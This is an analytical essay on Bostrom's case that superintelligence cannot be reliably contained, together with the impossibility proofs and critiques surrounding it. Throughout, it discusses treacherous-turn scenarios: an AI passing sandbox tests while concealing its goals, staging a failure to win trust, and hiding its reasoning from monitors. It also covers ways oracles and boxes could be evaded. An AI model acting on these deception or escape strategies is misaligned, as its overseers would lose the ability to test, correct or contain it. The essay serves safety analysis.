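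Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes the kind of inference that worries Bostrom. *Superintelligence 13* quotes him as saying that, as far as he can tell, AIs have not yet made a decision their creators regretted, and that if they do, people will change the algorithms. This approach fails if the first regrettable decision comes after the AI can stop people from changing it, though it is a sensible way to deal with most faults, even quite serious ones.

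The sandbox tests are weak evidence for a related reason. A treacherous AI that wants to get out would pass them, as a safe one would. If both are certain to pass, the result cannot distinguish them. Suppose researchers think there is a 70% chance that their AI is safe, a 20% chance that it is dangerous and clumsy, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and good at hiding it. A clumsy AI passes each test half the time, and the other two always pass. After ten passes, the researchers can almost rule out a clumsy AI, which had about a one in a thousand chance of passing every test. The probability that the AI is dangerous has fallen from 30% to about 12.5%, and nearly all of that is the chance that it is hiding the danger. Another thousand passes would barely change this probability.

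Bostrom warns that an AI planning a treacherous turn might not be trying to survive. If it expected a successor with much the same goal, it might not mind being shut down. It could then malfunction in an interesting way, leading the engineers who examined it to believe they had learned something important and to put more trust in the next system. A visible failure, a successful shutdown and a thorough investigation could therefore all be part of the AI's plan.

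In another of Bostrom's examples, the AI starts out honest. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. It implants them if it is already too strong to stop, and otherwise keeps quiet about the idea until it is. The earlier tests were right that the AI was behaving well and had no secret plan, but they couldn't show what it would do once it had more options.

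Danaher objects that this way of thinking has "profound epistemic costs". If good behaviour can never rule out a treacherous turn, then no amount of it can show that an AI is safe, and we might already have built a dangerous one that is hiding its abilities. Bostrom can avoid this conclusion for simple systems such as chess programs, because a treacherous turn requires an AI that can understand its situation, plan ahead and deceive people. Evidence that a system cannot do these things is evidence that it isn't treacherous. But this reply becomes less useful as systems become more capable, and it doesn't help with a superintelligence, which could do all of these things.

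People might also catch an AI when it first thinks of deceiving them, a moment Bostrom calls "the conception of deception". The AI may not be good at deception yet, and it may have revealed something before it realised that it should keep quiet. If people can read its thoughts, they may see the idea forming. Bostrom isn't optimistic about this, because an AI that expected people to watch its thoughts might learn to hide them too. That seems considerably harder than behaving well, since the AI would have to make a plan without appearing to think about it. The chance of catching it depends largely on the speed of the takeoff. People would probably catch some attempts at deception if the AI spent two years at the clumsy stage, but they might have no time to look if it passed through that stage in an afternoon.

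### Why Bostrom puts the goals first

If barriers may leak and tests may mislead, a project cannot safely keep a hostile superintelligence locked up for decades. The guards would have to stop every escape attempt by an AI that might be improving all the time. An AI that had no wish to harm people would not look for a way out, or at least would not misuse one. Bostrom therefore treats motivation selection as the main task and capability control as a temporary aid.

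Capability control is still important as a temporary measure while the work on the AI's goals is unfinished. The AI may be fairly weak during that time, so a box or a tripwire is much more likely to hold, and the AI's makers can still correct mistakes. They need to finish before it becomes strong enough to stop them from changing its goals.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom point out that even if one group contained its AI, this would not stop a less careful group from building an uncontained one. For this reason, the leader of the reading group, in *Superintelligence 13*, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, since both give people time but don't solve the problem. The leader adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as a friendly one, or might help people reach a more stable situation.

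Motivation selection faces the same difficulty with tests. People who believe they have given an AI good goals will want to check, and an AI with bad goals could pass. The sponsor's AI had exactly the goal its makers gave it, and that goal was wrong. So Bostrom needs a way to get the goals right that doesn't depend only on watching what the AI does. His objections to capability control are reasons to want such a method but don't show that one exists.

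### What Bostrom has said since

By 2025 Bostrom thought that much of what he had written about was beginning to happen. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) quotes him telling *The London Standard* that "it's all happening now" and that the world seemed on track towards human-level AI. He said the main challenges included making AI safe and in line with human values, and preventing people from using it for bad ends. He also said that completely reorganising society could be a good thing.

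Bostrom has not become more optimistic about the technical problem. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Raskin asked whether he felt lucky that his subject had become so popular. Bostrom answered that it would have been better if his warnings had been false. He said there do seem to be big difficulties with alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend), and called this "an unfortunate vindication". On his website, he writes that people could have used the years since the book to prepare but mostly spent them "on the couch munching potato chips", and that it is unclear whether they can get ready in time.

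Yet Bostrom doesn't want people to give up on superintelligence. In a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it at once would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

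Bostrom then asks how long it would be worth waiting for safety to improve. In his simplest model, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

$$P = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate now (1 in 40), $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and $r$ is how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, $r$ is about 0.105 and $P$ is about 19%. People who started with a 50% risk would wait about nine years, and those who started with 20% would wait about eight months. Either way, they would launch with almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

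That is an extraordinary risk to accept, and it follows largely from counting only the people alive today. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was also concerned with the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent, which makes waiting look much better. He deliberately leaves them out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and in a note above the forum version he stresses that anyone who wants to know the best timing overall would have to consider other important factors. Olle Haggstrom, a professor of mathematical statistics who had strongly praised the 2014 book, says the paper argues for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

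The paper favours a late pause, lasting between a few months and a few years, in many of its scenarios. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after people have built a system that is ready to become a superintelligence and before they fully deploy it. They could then study the actual system, run it in a restricted environment, and use its abilities to help make it safer. He suggests that a few weeks or months of very rapid progress might follow, then about a year of fast progress, and then much less.

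This gives containment and testing a larger role than one might expect from the author of the treacherous turn. In one version of the model, a system's chance of failing each safety test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time. Researchers start with no idea how dangerous their system is, which the model treats as an average risk of 50%. A single pass would lower that to about 20%, even before any work to make the system safer. A treacherous AI would break this rule, because it could be almost certain to cause a catastrophe and still pass every test. Bostrom says that the tests in the model are better at identifying systems that are "clearly terrible" than at measuring moderate risks, but in the 2014 story the most terrible system looked excellent. The pause might still help, for instance by giving researchers time to find ways of reading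 the AI's goals directly, but the test results would be much less trustworthy than they are in the model.

Bostrom also thinks that a badly managed pause could make things worse. It might come too early, so that people saw no benefit and refused to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less careful countries or secret military projects. Computers might keep improving while AI research stopped, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it resumed. A temporary ban might also become permanent, which he counts as a serious loss. He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead for extra precautions, because it needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but would carry more of these risks.

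Bostrom said that a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, according to Shortform's *#2525* (2026), a summary of his July interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. But he doubted that economic and competitive pressures would allow developers to slow down voluntarily. In the paper he writes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. A developer that paused for a year to examine its system would therefore probably lose its lead before it finished.

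## Is containment impossible, or only imperfect?

Bostrom argues only that nobody should be confident of keeping a superintelligence contained. Some philosophers and computer scientists say that it must escape, and one group published a mathematical proof in 2021. Others, including Bostrom in his work on machines that only answer questions, think imperfect containment is much better than none.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

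The philosopher David Chalmers once hoped that simulated worlds could contain a superintelligence. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of one of his talks, describes his plan to let programs evolve inside a fast virtual world until some of them became superintelligent, while people watched from outside. Chalmers thought this was the most plausible and the safest route to superintelligence. One of his rules was "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people leave a simulation.

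By 2010 he had decided that a leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. People gain nothing from a simulated world they never look at, and once they look, information gets out and affects what they do. The builders can presumably also let the inhabitants out, for example by connecting them to the internet. They might well want to, because a superintelligence could do far more good in our world than in its own. A superintelligence that understood this could work out what to say to persuade them.

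A superintelligence might not need to talk to the people watching it. If it had read human books, it could predict how they would react and behave inside its own world in ways that made them want to free it. Chalmers concluded that information must be kept from getting in as well as out. But even an AI that had read nothing could examine its world for signs of a designer, and it might try to escape on the chance that there was one. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed.

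Chalmers is right that observing a contained AI lets information out, but that doesn't let the AI out. If a simulated mathematician proves a theorem and someone outside reads the proof, the mathematician is still inside the simulation. Chalmers's conclusion requires that a superintelligence could always find something that would make people release it, which depends on how well people resist persuasion. He also advised keeping an AI ignorant of us, but developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing.

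Chalmers still recommended simulated worlds for early systems, which might not find a way out for some time. If people disliked what they saw in a simulation, they could slow it down and work on a different one. He preferred this to switching it off, which might kill conscious beings. He also suggested running the simulated creatures' minds outside the simulated physics. A creature that examined its own head would then find no brain there and would have trouble improving itself.

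### Yampolskiy's case against control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader claim than Chalmers. He thinks people cannot fully control a superintelligence by any method, whether they use boxes or try to give it good goals. Yampolskiy (2020) begins *On Controllability of AI* by criticizing AI safety research for assuming that control is possible. Computer scientists normally check that a problem has a solution before they spend years looking for one, but he could find no proof that control is possible, nor even a rigorous argument for it.

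He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, because he thinks people will face it eventually and will have only one attempt at controlling it. He accepts that people can completely control simple programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. For the hardest case, he thinks the best they can hope for is "Safer AI", which he doesn't consider good enough when the danger is extinction.

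The complaint about missing proofs is fair, but the lack of a proof that control is possible does not make it impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, on this point. Yudkowsky argues that calling something impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it.

Yampolskiy has also argued in a podcast interview that permanent control is like a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into premises. To guarantee safety forever, people would have to write the most complex software in history without bugs and keep it bug-free for a hundred years or more. Nobody has done this for any complex software. A system that rewrites itself makes the task harder, since it could store parts of its code somewhere in the outside world where the people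 checking it would not look. People can recover from an ordinary computer security mistake, but not from extinction.

The comparison with a perpetual motion machine works if the yearly risk never falls. A system with a 1% chance of a fatal failure each year has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century, and in the long run it is almost certain to fail. But if people learned enough to halve the risk every ten years, the chance that it never failed would be about 82%. Perpetual motion machines violate a law of physics, but no such law prevents the risk from falling in this way. Software with bugs could also still contain an AI, as long as the AI couldn't use the bugs to get out, though this would be very hard to ensure with a superintelligence.

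Yampolskiy also writes that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence is at risk. That may be a sensible standard for deciding whether to build a superintelligence, but if somebody is going to build one anyway, it is a poor reason to ignore an imperfect box. Cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% would be an enormous improvement.

### The proof from the halting problem

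Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to settle the question in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) with a result Turing proved in 1936. The version they published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021 has the same proof.

Turing's result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a predictor could do this correctly for every program and every input. Someone could then write a program that applies the predictor to its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping if the prediction is that it will run for ever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such predictor can exist. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes that more computing power does not remove the contradiction.

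Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would also be a perfect predictor of halting:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then, if $T$ stops, does something that harms people.
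3. Running $T$ harms nobody, because it has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm harms people if $T$ stops on $I$, and otherwise it does not.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The result reveals whether $T$ stops:

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

5. This works for every $T$ and $I$, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

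Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the difficulty with a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it opens a safe that it must never open. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, no such number exists. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Anyone can understand every line of the code, but nobody can yet certify it. Running the program for a while doesn't help much, since there is no exception to the conjecture below four quintillion.

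Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world, and that one of the actions available to it would harm people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" uses "containable" in a more demanding sense than most people would. It calls a superintelligence containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever its action would harm people and lets it act otherwise. A machine that people never allow to do anything fails the second half of this definition, however securely it is confined. The 2021 version begins by supposing that people can "perfectly contain" the AI while experts test it, then proves that the experts could not have an infallible test for when to let it out. The proof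 is about predicting what programs do, and doesn't show that a superintelligence could escape physical confinement.

The wording also became more careful between the two versions. The 2016 abstract called containment impossible in principle, while the 2021 abstract called only "total containment" impossible. The later version adds that people would at best have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which is much less frightening than the title suggests. The Max Planck Society, one of whose institutes took part in the work, still announced it under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

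### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that no single procedure can be right about every program, but people trying to contain an AI want to know about only one program, or a few. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge compares this with mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have likewise proved that particular pieces of complicated software do what they should.

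The busy beaver problem, an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues, who published the proof, supports both sides. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that, for its number of internal states, writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues reported in 2021 that even with five states, about 40 machines remained unsolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them, and proved that the longest-running five-state machine that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. So a problem that is unsolvable in general may be solvable in each case that people care about. But these machines took decades to settle, and they are far simpler than any AI.

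Alfonseca and colleagues would answer that a superintelligence is not one program in the relevant sense, because it could run any other program as part of its work. CSER replies that people could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. It also points out that a person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program by hand, and that this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose which calculations to do, usually for a reason.

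That seems right, and the proof gives another reason to doubt the assumption. In step 3, $T$ can be any program, and running it is harmless because it has no contact with the outside world. The proof therefore relies on a working box for $T$. HaltHarm is dangerous only because it can also take a harmful action. If people could remove every harmful action an AI can take, they would not need to predict its calculations. They may be unable to do this with a superintelligence, since even a sentence on a screen might harm whoever believes it. But Bostrom and Chalmers had already made that point without the halting problem.

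People could also limit the machine. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, and propose building one from parts already proved safe, with a guarantee that it always stops. A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations on each input is guaranteed to stop. Testing such a network on every possible input is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, because an input of only 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, has around $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible values.

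Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The filter is only as good as this program, and somebody has to write one that recognises harm. Their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also warns that the guarantee may disappear when the network runs in a loop, as a language model does when used as an agent. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps.

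Pérez-Acle considers checking a program's behavior only up to a time limit. If people care only about what a program does in its first million steps, they can run it in a sandbox for that many steps and see. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A simulation tested eight checkers, each on a program written to defeat it. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right at every time limit, and the seven faster ones were wrong at every limit.

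A gatekeeper can also refuse every program it cannot clear. Pérez-Acle proves that this works if people can check programs against a list that includes every program they must allow and excludes every program they must refuse. Linux already uses such a gatekeeper for small programs that extend its core, admitting those it can prove safe and rejecting the rest, including some that are safe.

| What people want | Can they have it? | The catch |
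|---|---|---|
| A checker that always finishes and is right about every program | No | |
| To detect every program that does a forbidden thing | Yes, by watching it | The program has done it by then, unless it is in a sandbox |
| A checker that is right about the first million steps | Yes | In the worst case it takes about as long as running the program |
| A gatekeeper that never admits an unsafe program | Yes | It refuses some safe ones |

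A cautious gatekeeper refuses some safe programs, and how many depends on how sophisticated its test is. Pérez-Acle tried the crudest rule, refusing any program that contains a forbidden instruction, on every possible machine of a very simple kind. It admitted 72% of the safe machines with three states but only 47% of those with five. Hard cases were rare in another test, on 2.2 million random programs. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps caught them all. But random programs are a bad guide to a superintelligence, which might deliberately write programs that are hard to judge. This would not help it get past a cautious gatekeeper, which refuses any program it cannot judge.

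Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar drawback. If a system makes no false claims, and people trust it to make none, there are problems that people can provably solve and the system cannot. For example, suppose a program opens the safe if the gatekeeper approves it and does nothing otherwise. A reliable gatekeeper can never approve this program, because the program would then open the safe. Anyone who trusts the gatekeeper can therefore see that the program is harmless, but the gatekeeper still has to refuse it.

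### Machines that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that none of this is enough for an AI that changes its own code. People might certify today's version, but no algorithm can always determine whether the next version will be safe. He objects to Melo and colleagues' proposal for the same reason. They can check one finite machine, but a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of infinitely many, and no procedure covers them all. He also thinks having one AI supervise another would not help, because a supervisor that could audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would need its own supervisor.

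The first of these results again covers all possible changes. People could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety, so the AI would improve more slowly or sometimes not at all. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that such a system is no longer fully general, and he describes boxing and similar measures as "mandatory structural sacrifices". That may be true, but somebody building a box has already decided to sacrifice generality.

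His claim about supervisors is less convincing, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A small program with no understanding of mathematics can check every step of a proof that no human could have discovered. This helps only where people can state precisely what they want proved. They can state "this program never writes to the network" precisely, but nobody knows how to do the same for "this advice will not harm anyone".

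The impossibility results therefore add less to Bostrom's case than their titles suggest. They apply as much to a phone app as to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues note that we are rightly confident that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, even though nobody can prove it. They doubt that we could be as confident about a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it arises because a superintelligence might be trying to escape, which was already Bostrom's reason for thinking it couldn't be contained.

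### Why a leaky box might still help

An oracle is a contained AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to control one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong explains why he thinks the approach is worth pursuing despite its imperfections.

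Armstrong accepts most of the pessimists' case. He expects a superintelligent oracle to be very persuasive, and imagines it as a committee of extremely clever and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. But he points out that a good physical box leaves persuasion as the only way out, whereas an AI with access to a factory could escape in countless other ways. He recommends simple barriers over sophisticated ones, because an oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock through a blinking light but cannot break through a wall without limbs.

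Armstrong also argues that a safe oracle is easier to define than a safe free agent. Suppose that libertarians, communists and several religious groups each want to build an AI that acts in the world. Each group would have to give its AI most of the group's values, and the groups would disagree about nearly all of them. If they wanted oracles instead, they would all want the same thing, an AI that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. Armstrong compares the two tasks by the length of the shortest complete description of each, a measure known as Kolmogorov complexity. A full description of a group's values would be very long, so he thinks a safe free agent is harder by many orders of magnitude, though he warns against taking the measure too literally.

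A short description can set a very hard task. "Find the prime factors of this thousand-digit number" is much shorter than a telephone directory, but copying the directory is easier. The description of an oracle is also longer than it looks. Armstrong himself notes that "staying in the box" must allow the computer's waste heat to escape but forbid building a laser, and that "the oracle" must include any copies or close imitations of it. Armstrong's argument does show that people could agree on what they wanted, which would remove one serious obstacle.

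In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky objects that a very powerful system that doesn't share our values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". Such an oracle might want more computers to make it surer of its answers, and would have no reason to care who was using them. So a safe oracle may need some of the values that Armstrong hoped to leave out.

Readers of Armstrong's post *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* objected that an oracle that accurately answers every question would tell a murderer how to make a biological weapon. The reply was that each group would want its enemies' oracles to refuse some questions, but that all groups would want much the same from their own. This defends the claim that oracles are easier to specify, but it means that an oracle could be safe for its owners and still help them harm other people.

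Armstrong's last reason is that people can add further precautions to a box:

- They can allow the oracle only three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which is almost as strict as the yes-or-no box that Bostrom considered.
- They can reset it after every question, which makes some long-term plans impossible.
- They can put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would work only if all of them happened to tell the same one.
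- They can ask it only questions that people could answer themselves with enough time, and then thoroughly check a random sample of the answers.

The random checks, for example, would catch a habitual liar but probably miss an oracle that saved its lie for the one answer that mattered. An oracle that lied in 1% of its answers would have about a one in 23,000 chance of passing a thousand checks, while one that lied once in 100,000 answers would have a 99% chance. The checks also cover only questions that people could have answered without the oracle, and people would most want to ask it questions they couldn't answer themselves.

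Extra layers of containment reduce the risk much less if they all fail for the same reason. Three independent barriers that each have a 10% chance of failing will all fail together only 0.1% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance that the AI is clever enough to defeat any barrier people can build, the overall risk is about 5.1%, and adding more barriers would hardly reduce it. Chalmers and Yampolskiy are thinking about an AI for which that 5% would be close to 100%. Armstrong's layers are most useful against a system that might be cleverer than its guards but still has limits, and the first dangerous systems could well be of this kind.

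Another approach is to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate people by rewarding it only for answers that nobody reads. For example, it might predict next month's wheat price every day. On a few days chosen at random, a machine would lock the answer away unread and later score it against the real price. On all other days, people would read the answer and the oracle would get no score. Influencing readers could then never improve its score. This works only for questions that a machine can score later, and only if the oracle's sole goal is its score.

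Armstrong found reviewing these methods "a generally discouraging exercise", though he attributed this partly to how little work anyone had done on them. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) treats containment mainly as a way for researchers to test an AI safely before they use it.

### Does a box only buy time?

Muehlhauser and Bostrom's worry about less careful groups applies even if a box works perfectly. If one company keeps its superintelligence confined for ten years and another releases a dangerous one after two, the first company's box has protected people for at most two years.

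Building an AI with good goals would not by itself solve this problem either. The AI would have to stop the other company, or help people to stop it, and an AI with that much power would alarm many people. A contained AI could at least help with advice. In *Re: Passive AI*, a 2005 message to a mailing list, Bostrom suggested that a wise user could ask an oracle questions that would make the later steps safer. An unwise user might ask dangerous questions, but without the oracle would presumably have built an unsafe AI directly. He also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly AI.

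The most useful advice would be about how to make an AI safe, but an oracle with bad goals would have every reason to give bad advice. People would do better to ask for things that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a flaw in their own security software or a proof that a program never does a precisely defined thing. If they asked whether the design for the next AI was safe, they would have to take the oracle's word for it. A contained AI could also give people more time without their relying on its advice. If researchers caught it trying to escape, they could show the evidence to other developers and to governments, who might then slow down too.

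The time a box provides also depends on how much it slows its developer down. Suppose a careful developer is four months ahead of a rival, and its box slows its research by 30%. The rival gains 0.3 months of progress every month, so it catches up after about 13 months. If the box is so tight that the developer makes no progress, the rival catches up in four months. So the developer would have to choose between a loose box it could use for about a year and a tight one it could use for a few months, without knowing how tight a box its AI required.

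## The view that intelligence does not bring that much power

Several critics think Bostrom passes too quickly over the ways that resources and time limit what intelligence can do. A brilliant general needs fuel for the tanks, and a brilliant chemist has to wait for a reaction to finish. These critics can accept that a superintelligence has escaped and still doubt that it could turn a small foothold into overwhelming power.

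### Elephants, mice and cats

Ernest Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. He admired the chapters on the routes to superintelligence, but objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom's main evidence is the comparison with other apes, in which a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. Davis replies that a much larger increase took place earlier, as animals evolved before humans, and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we do to a mouse, and Davis asks what happens if it compares to us more as an elephant does to a mouse.

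An elephant's brain weighs about five kilograms and a mouse's less than half a gram, yet elephants have little power over mice. Brain weight is a poor measure of intelligence, and Davis himself says that we have no useful way to compare intelligence across species. Still, the example suggests that animals can grow much more intelligent over millions of years without gaining much power. Human power then rose very steeply, probably because language let each generation build on what the last had learned. The comparison between humans and apes shows that such a jump can happen, but not that there is another above the human level. In Bostrom's favour, an AI would start with everything people have written down, whereas the elephant's ancestors had no such store of knowledge to apply their extra intelligence to.

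Davis also accuses Bostrom of crediting a superintelligence with "virtual omnipotence", so that it could easily outsmart eight billion people working together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom claims nothing that strong. MIRI is right, and to survive, an AI would only need more power than whoever was trying to stop it. But then it matters how much more power a given amount of intelligence brings, which Bostrom does not estimate.

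Davis thinks it is easy to build an off switch that works. The makers would put a device inside the machine, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. This might well stop a robot, but it would not stop copies of a program on other people's computers, which is the situation that worries Bostrom. Davis accepts that something can always go wrong, and says he would not object to rules that halted AI research far short of human intelligence.

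Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer, criticized Bostrom's argument in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He lists six premises that he thinks the argument needs: thinking minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, many other kinds of mind are possible, computers can still become much smaller and faster, an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed, and it would want to improve itself. None of these is about power, so someone could accept all six and still expect an extremely clever machine to be unable to do very much. Ceglowski's best-known example is Stephen Hawking trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking could understand the cat perfectly and still fail because he couldn't physically move it, and a new AI wouldn't have a body at all.

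Hawking would presumably have asked someone else to put the cat in the carrier. Bostrom makes roughly this point when he writes that an AI might need only one compliant person. People as a group also decide where most cats live and whether they breed, even if one person sometimes can't get a cat into a carrier. The example is more convincing for an AI that has to win quickly and alone than for one that has time and helpers.

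### From "possible" to "likely"

Ben Goertzel (2015), who leads an open-source project to build general AI, accepts much more of Bostrom's case. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, he agrees that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI fairly soon and would be vastly smarter than us. But he objects that Bostrom argues carefully that a terrible outcome is possible and then writes as if it were likely. In Goertzel's view, Chapter 8 of Bostrom's book, "Is the default outcome doom?", shows only that doom is plausible.

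Goertzel divides the argument into three claims: that many possible minds would be far more powerful than us and indifferent to us, that the AIs we build, or their descendants, will be like that, and that such AIs would do things that are bad for us. He finds the first hard to dispute and thinks nobody can know much about the last, since very advanced AIs might go somewhere else and leave us alone. He mainly doubts that our own AIs would be indifferent. Developers will design, teach and work with them, so they may care about people even if a mind picked at random from all possible minds might not. He is equally unimpressed by the orthogonality thesis because it concerns only what is possible "in principle", and he notes that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken.

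MIRI replies to this kind of doubt in *The Problem* (2024), a statement of its position. It argues that not knowing the details does not make good outcomes as likely as bad ones, just as having two possible results does not give a lottery ticket a 50% chance of winning. MIRI thinks bad outcomes are more likely because most goals an AI could have would be bad for us. Reasoning this way about odds works for lotteries, where we know how many tickets there are and that the draw is fair, but Goertzel's point is that AI developers are not picking goals at random. To answer him, MIRI needs its separate argument that current training methods give developers little control over an AI's goals.

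Goertzel's charge is fair against some of Bostrom's claims. Bostrom told Oxford University Press that a superintelligence's plans "would very likely work", and the ape comparison cannot support a probability anywhere near that high. But Bostrom's more modest conclusion, that nobody should be confident of keeping control, requires only a serious possibility of losing it, and Goertzel concedes that the danger is hard to rule out.

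### Power from tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the whole debate should focus on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today can do far more than people could 20,000 years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, comparable to electricity or the internet. They therefore compare an AI with people using AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent.

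This is a good correction to the comparison with apes, since gorillas never had humans helping them. It assumes that people can trust the AI that helps them and will have it in time. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, and say they are setting out a worldview rather than trying to answer every argument for superintelligence. They also expect AI to be used in safety-critical work only decades after it becomes capable of it, because institutions and regulators move slowly. That delay would keep an AI out of power stations if someone had to install it there, but would do less to stop one that broke in.

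MIRI draws the opposite lesson from the history of tools. It asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times as fast as we do. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, and would win a war against us for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

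MIRI admits that technology would not arrive ten thousand times sooner, because a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't let anyone shop for groceries a hundred times faster. The size of this effect depends on how much of the work is waiting. If a fraction $w$ of a project's time goes on experiments and construction that nobody can hurry, and the AI does the rest $s$ times faster, the project takes

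$$w + \frac{1-w}{s}$$

of its original time. With $s = 10{,}000$, a ten-year project that is one-tenth waiting takes about a year. If it is half waiting, it takes five years, and thinking a million times faster would hardly help.

MIRI expects a superintelligence to spend less time waiting for experiments. It could plan carefully and run cheap simulations, as engineers who design space probes already do because real tests cost so much. It could also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, on which experiments go quickly. Both methods seem plausible, but how much time they would save depends on facts about chemistry and manufacturing that nobody knows yet. The time saved matters because an AI that needed a hidden laboratory for five years would be far easier to catch than one that needed it for five weeks.

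### How far ahead anyone can see

Some tasks may also have a ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and they make a similar prediction about persuasion. Narayanan argues in a set of slides that most tasks aren't like chess, in which machines have far surpassed people.

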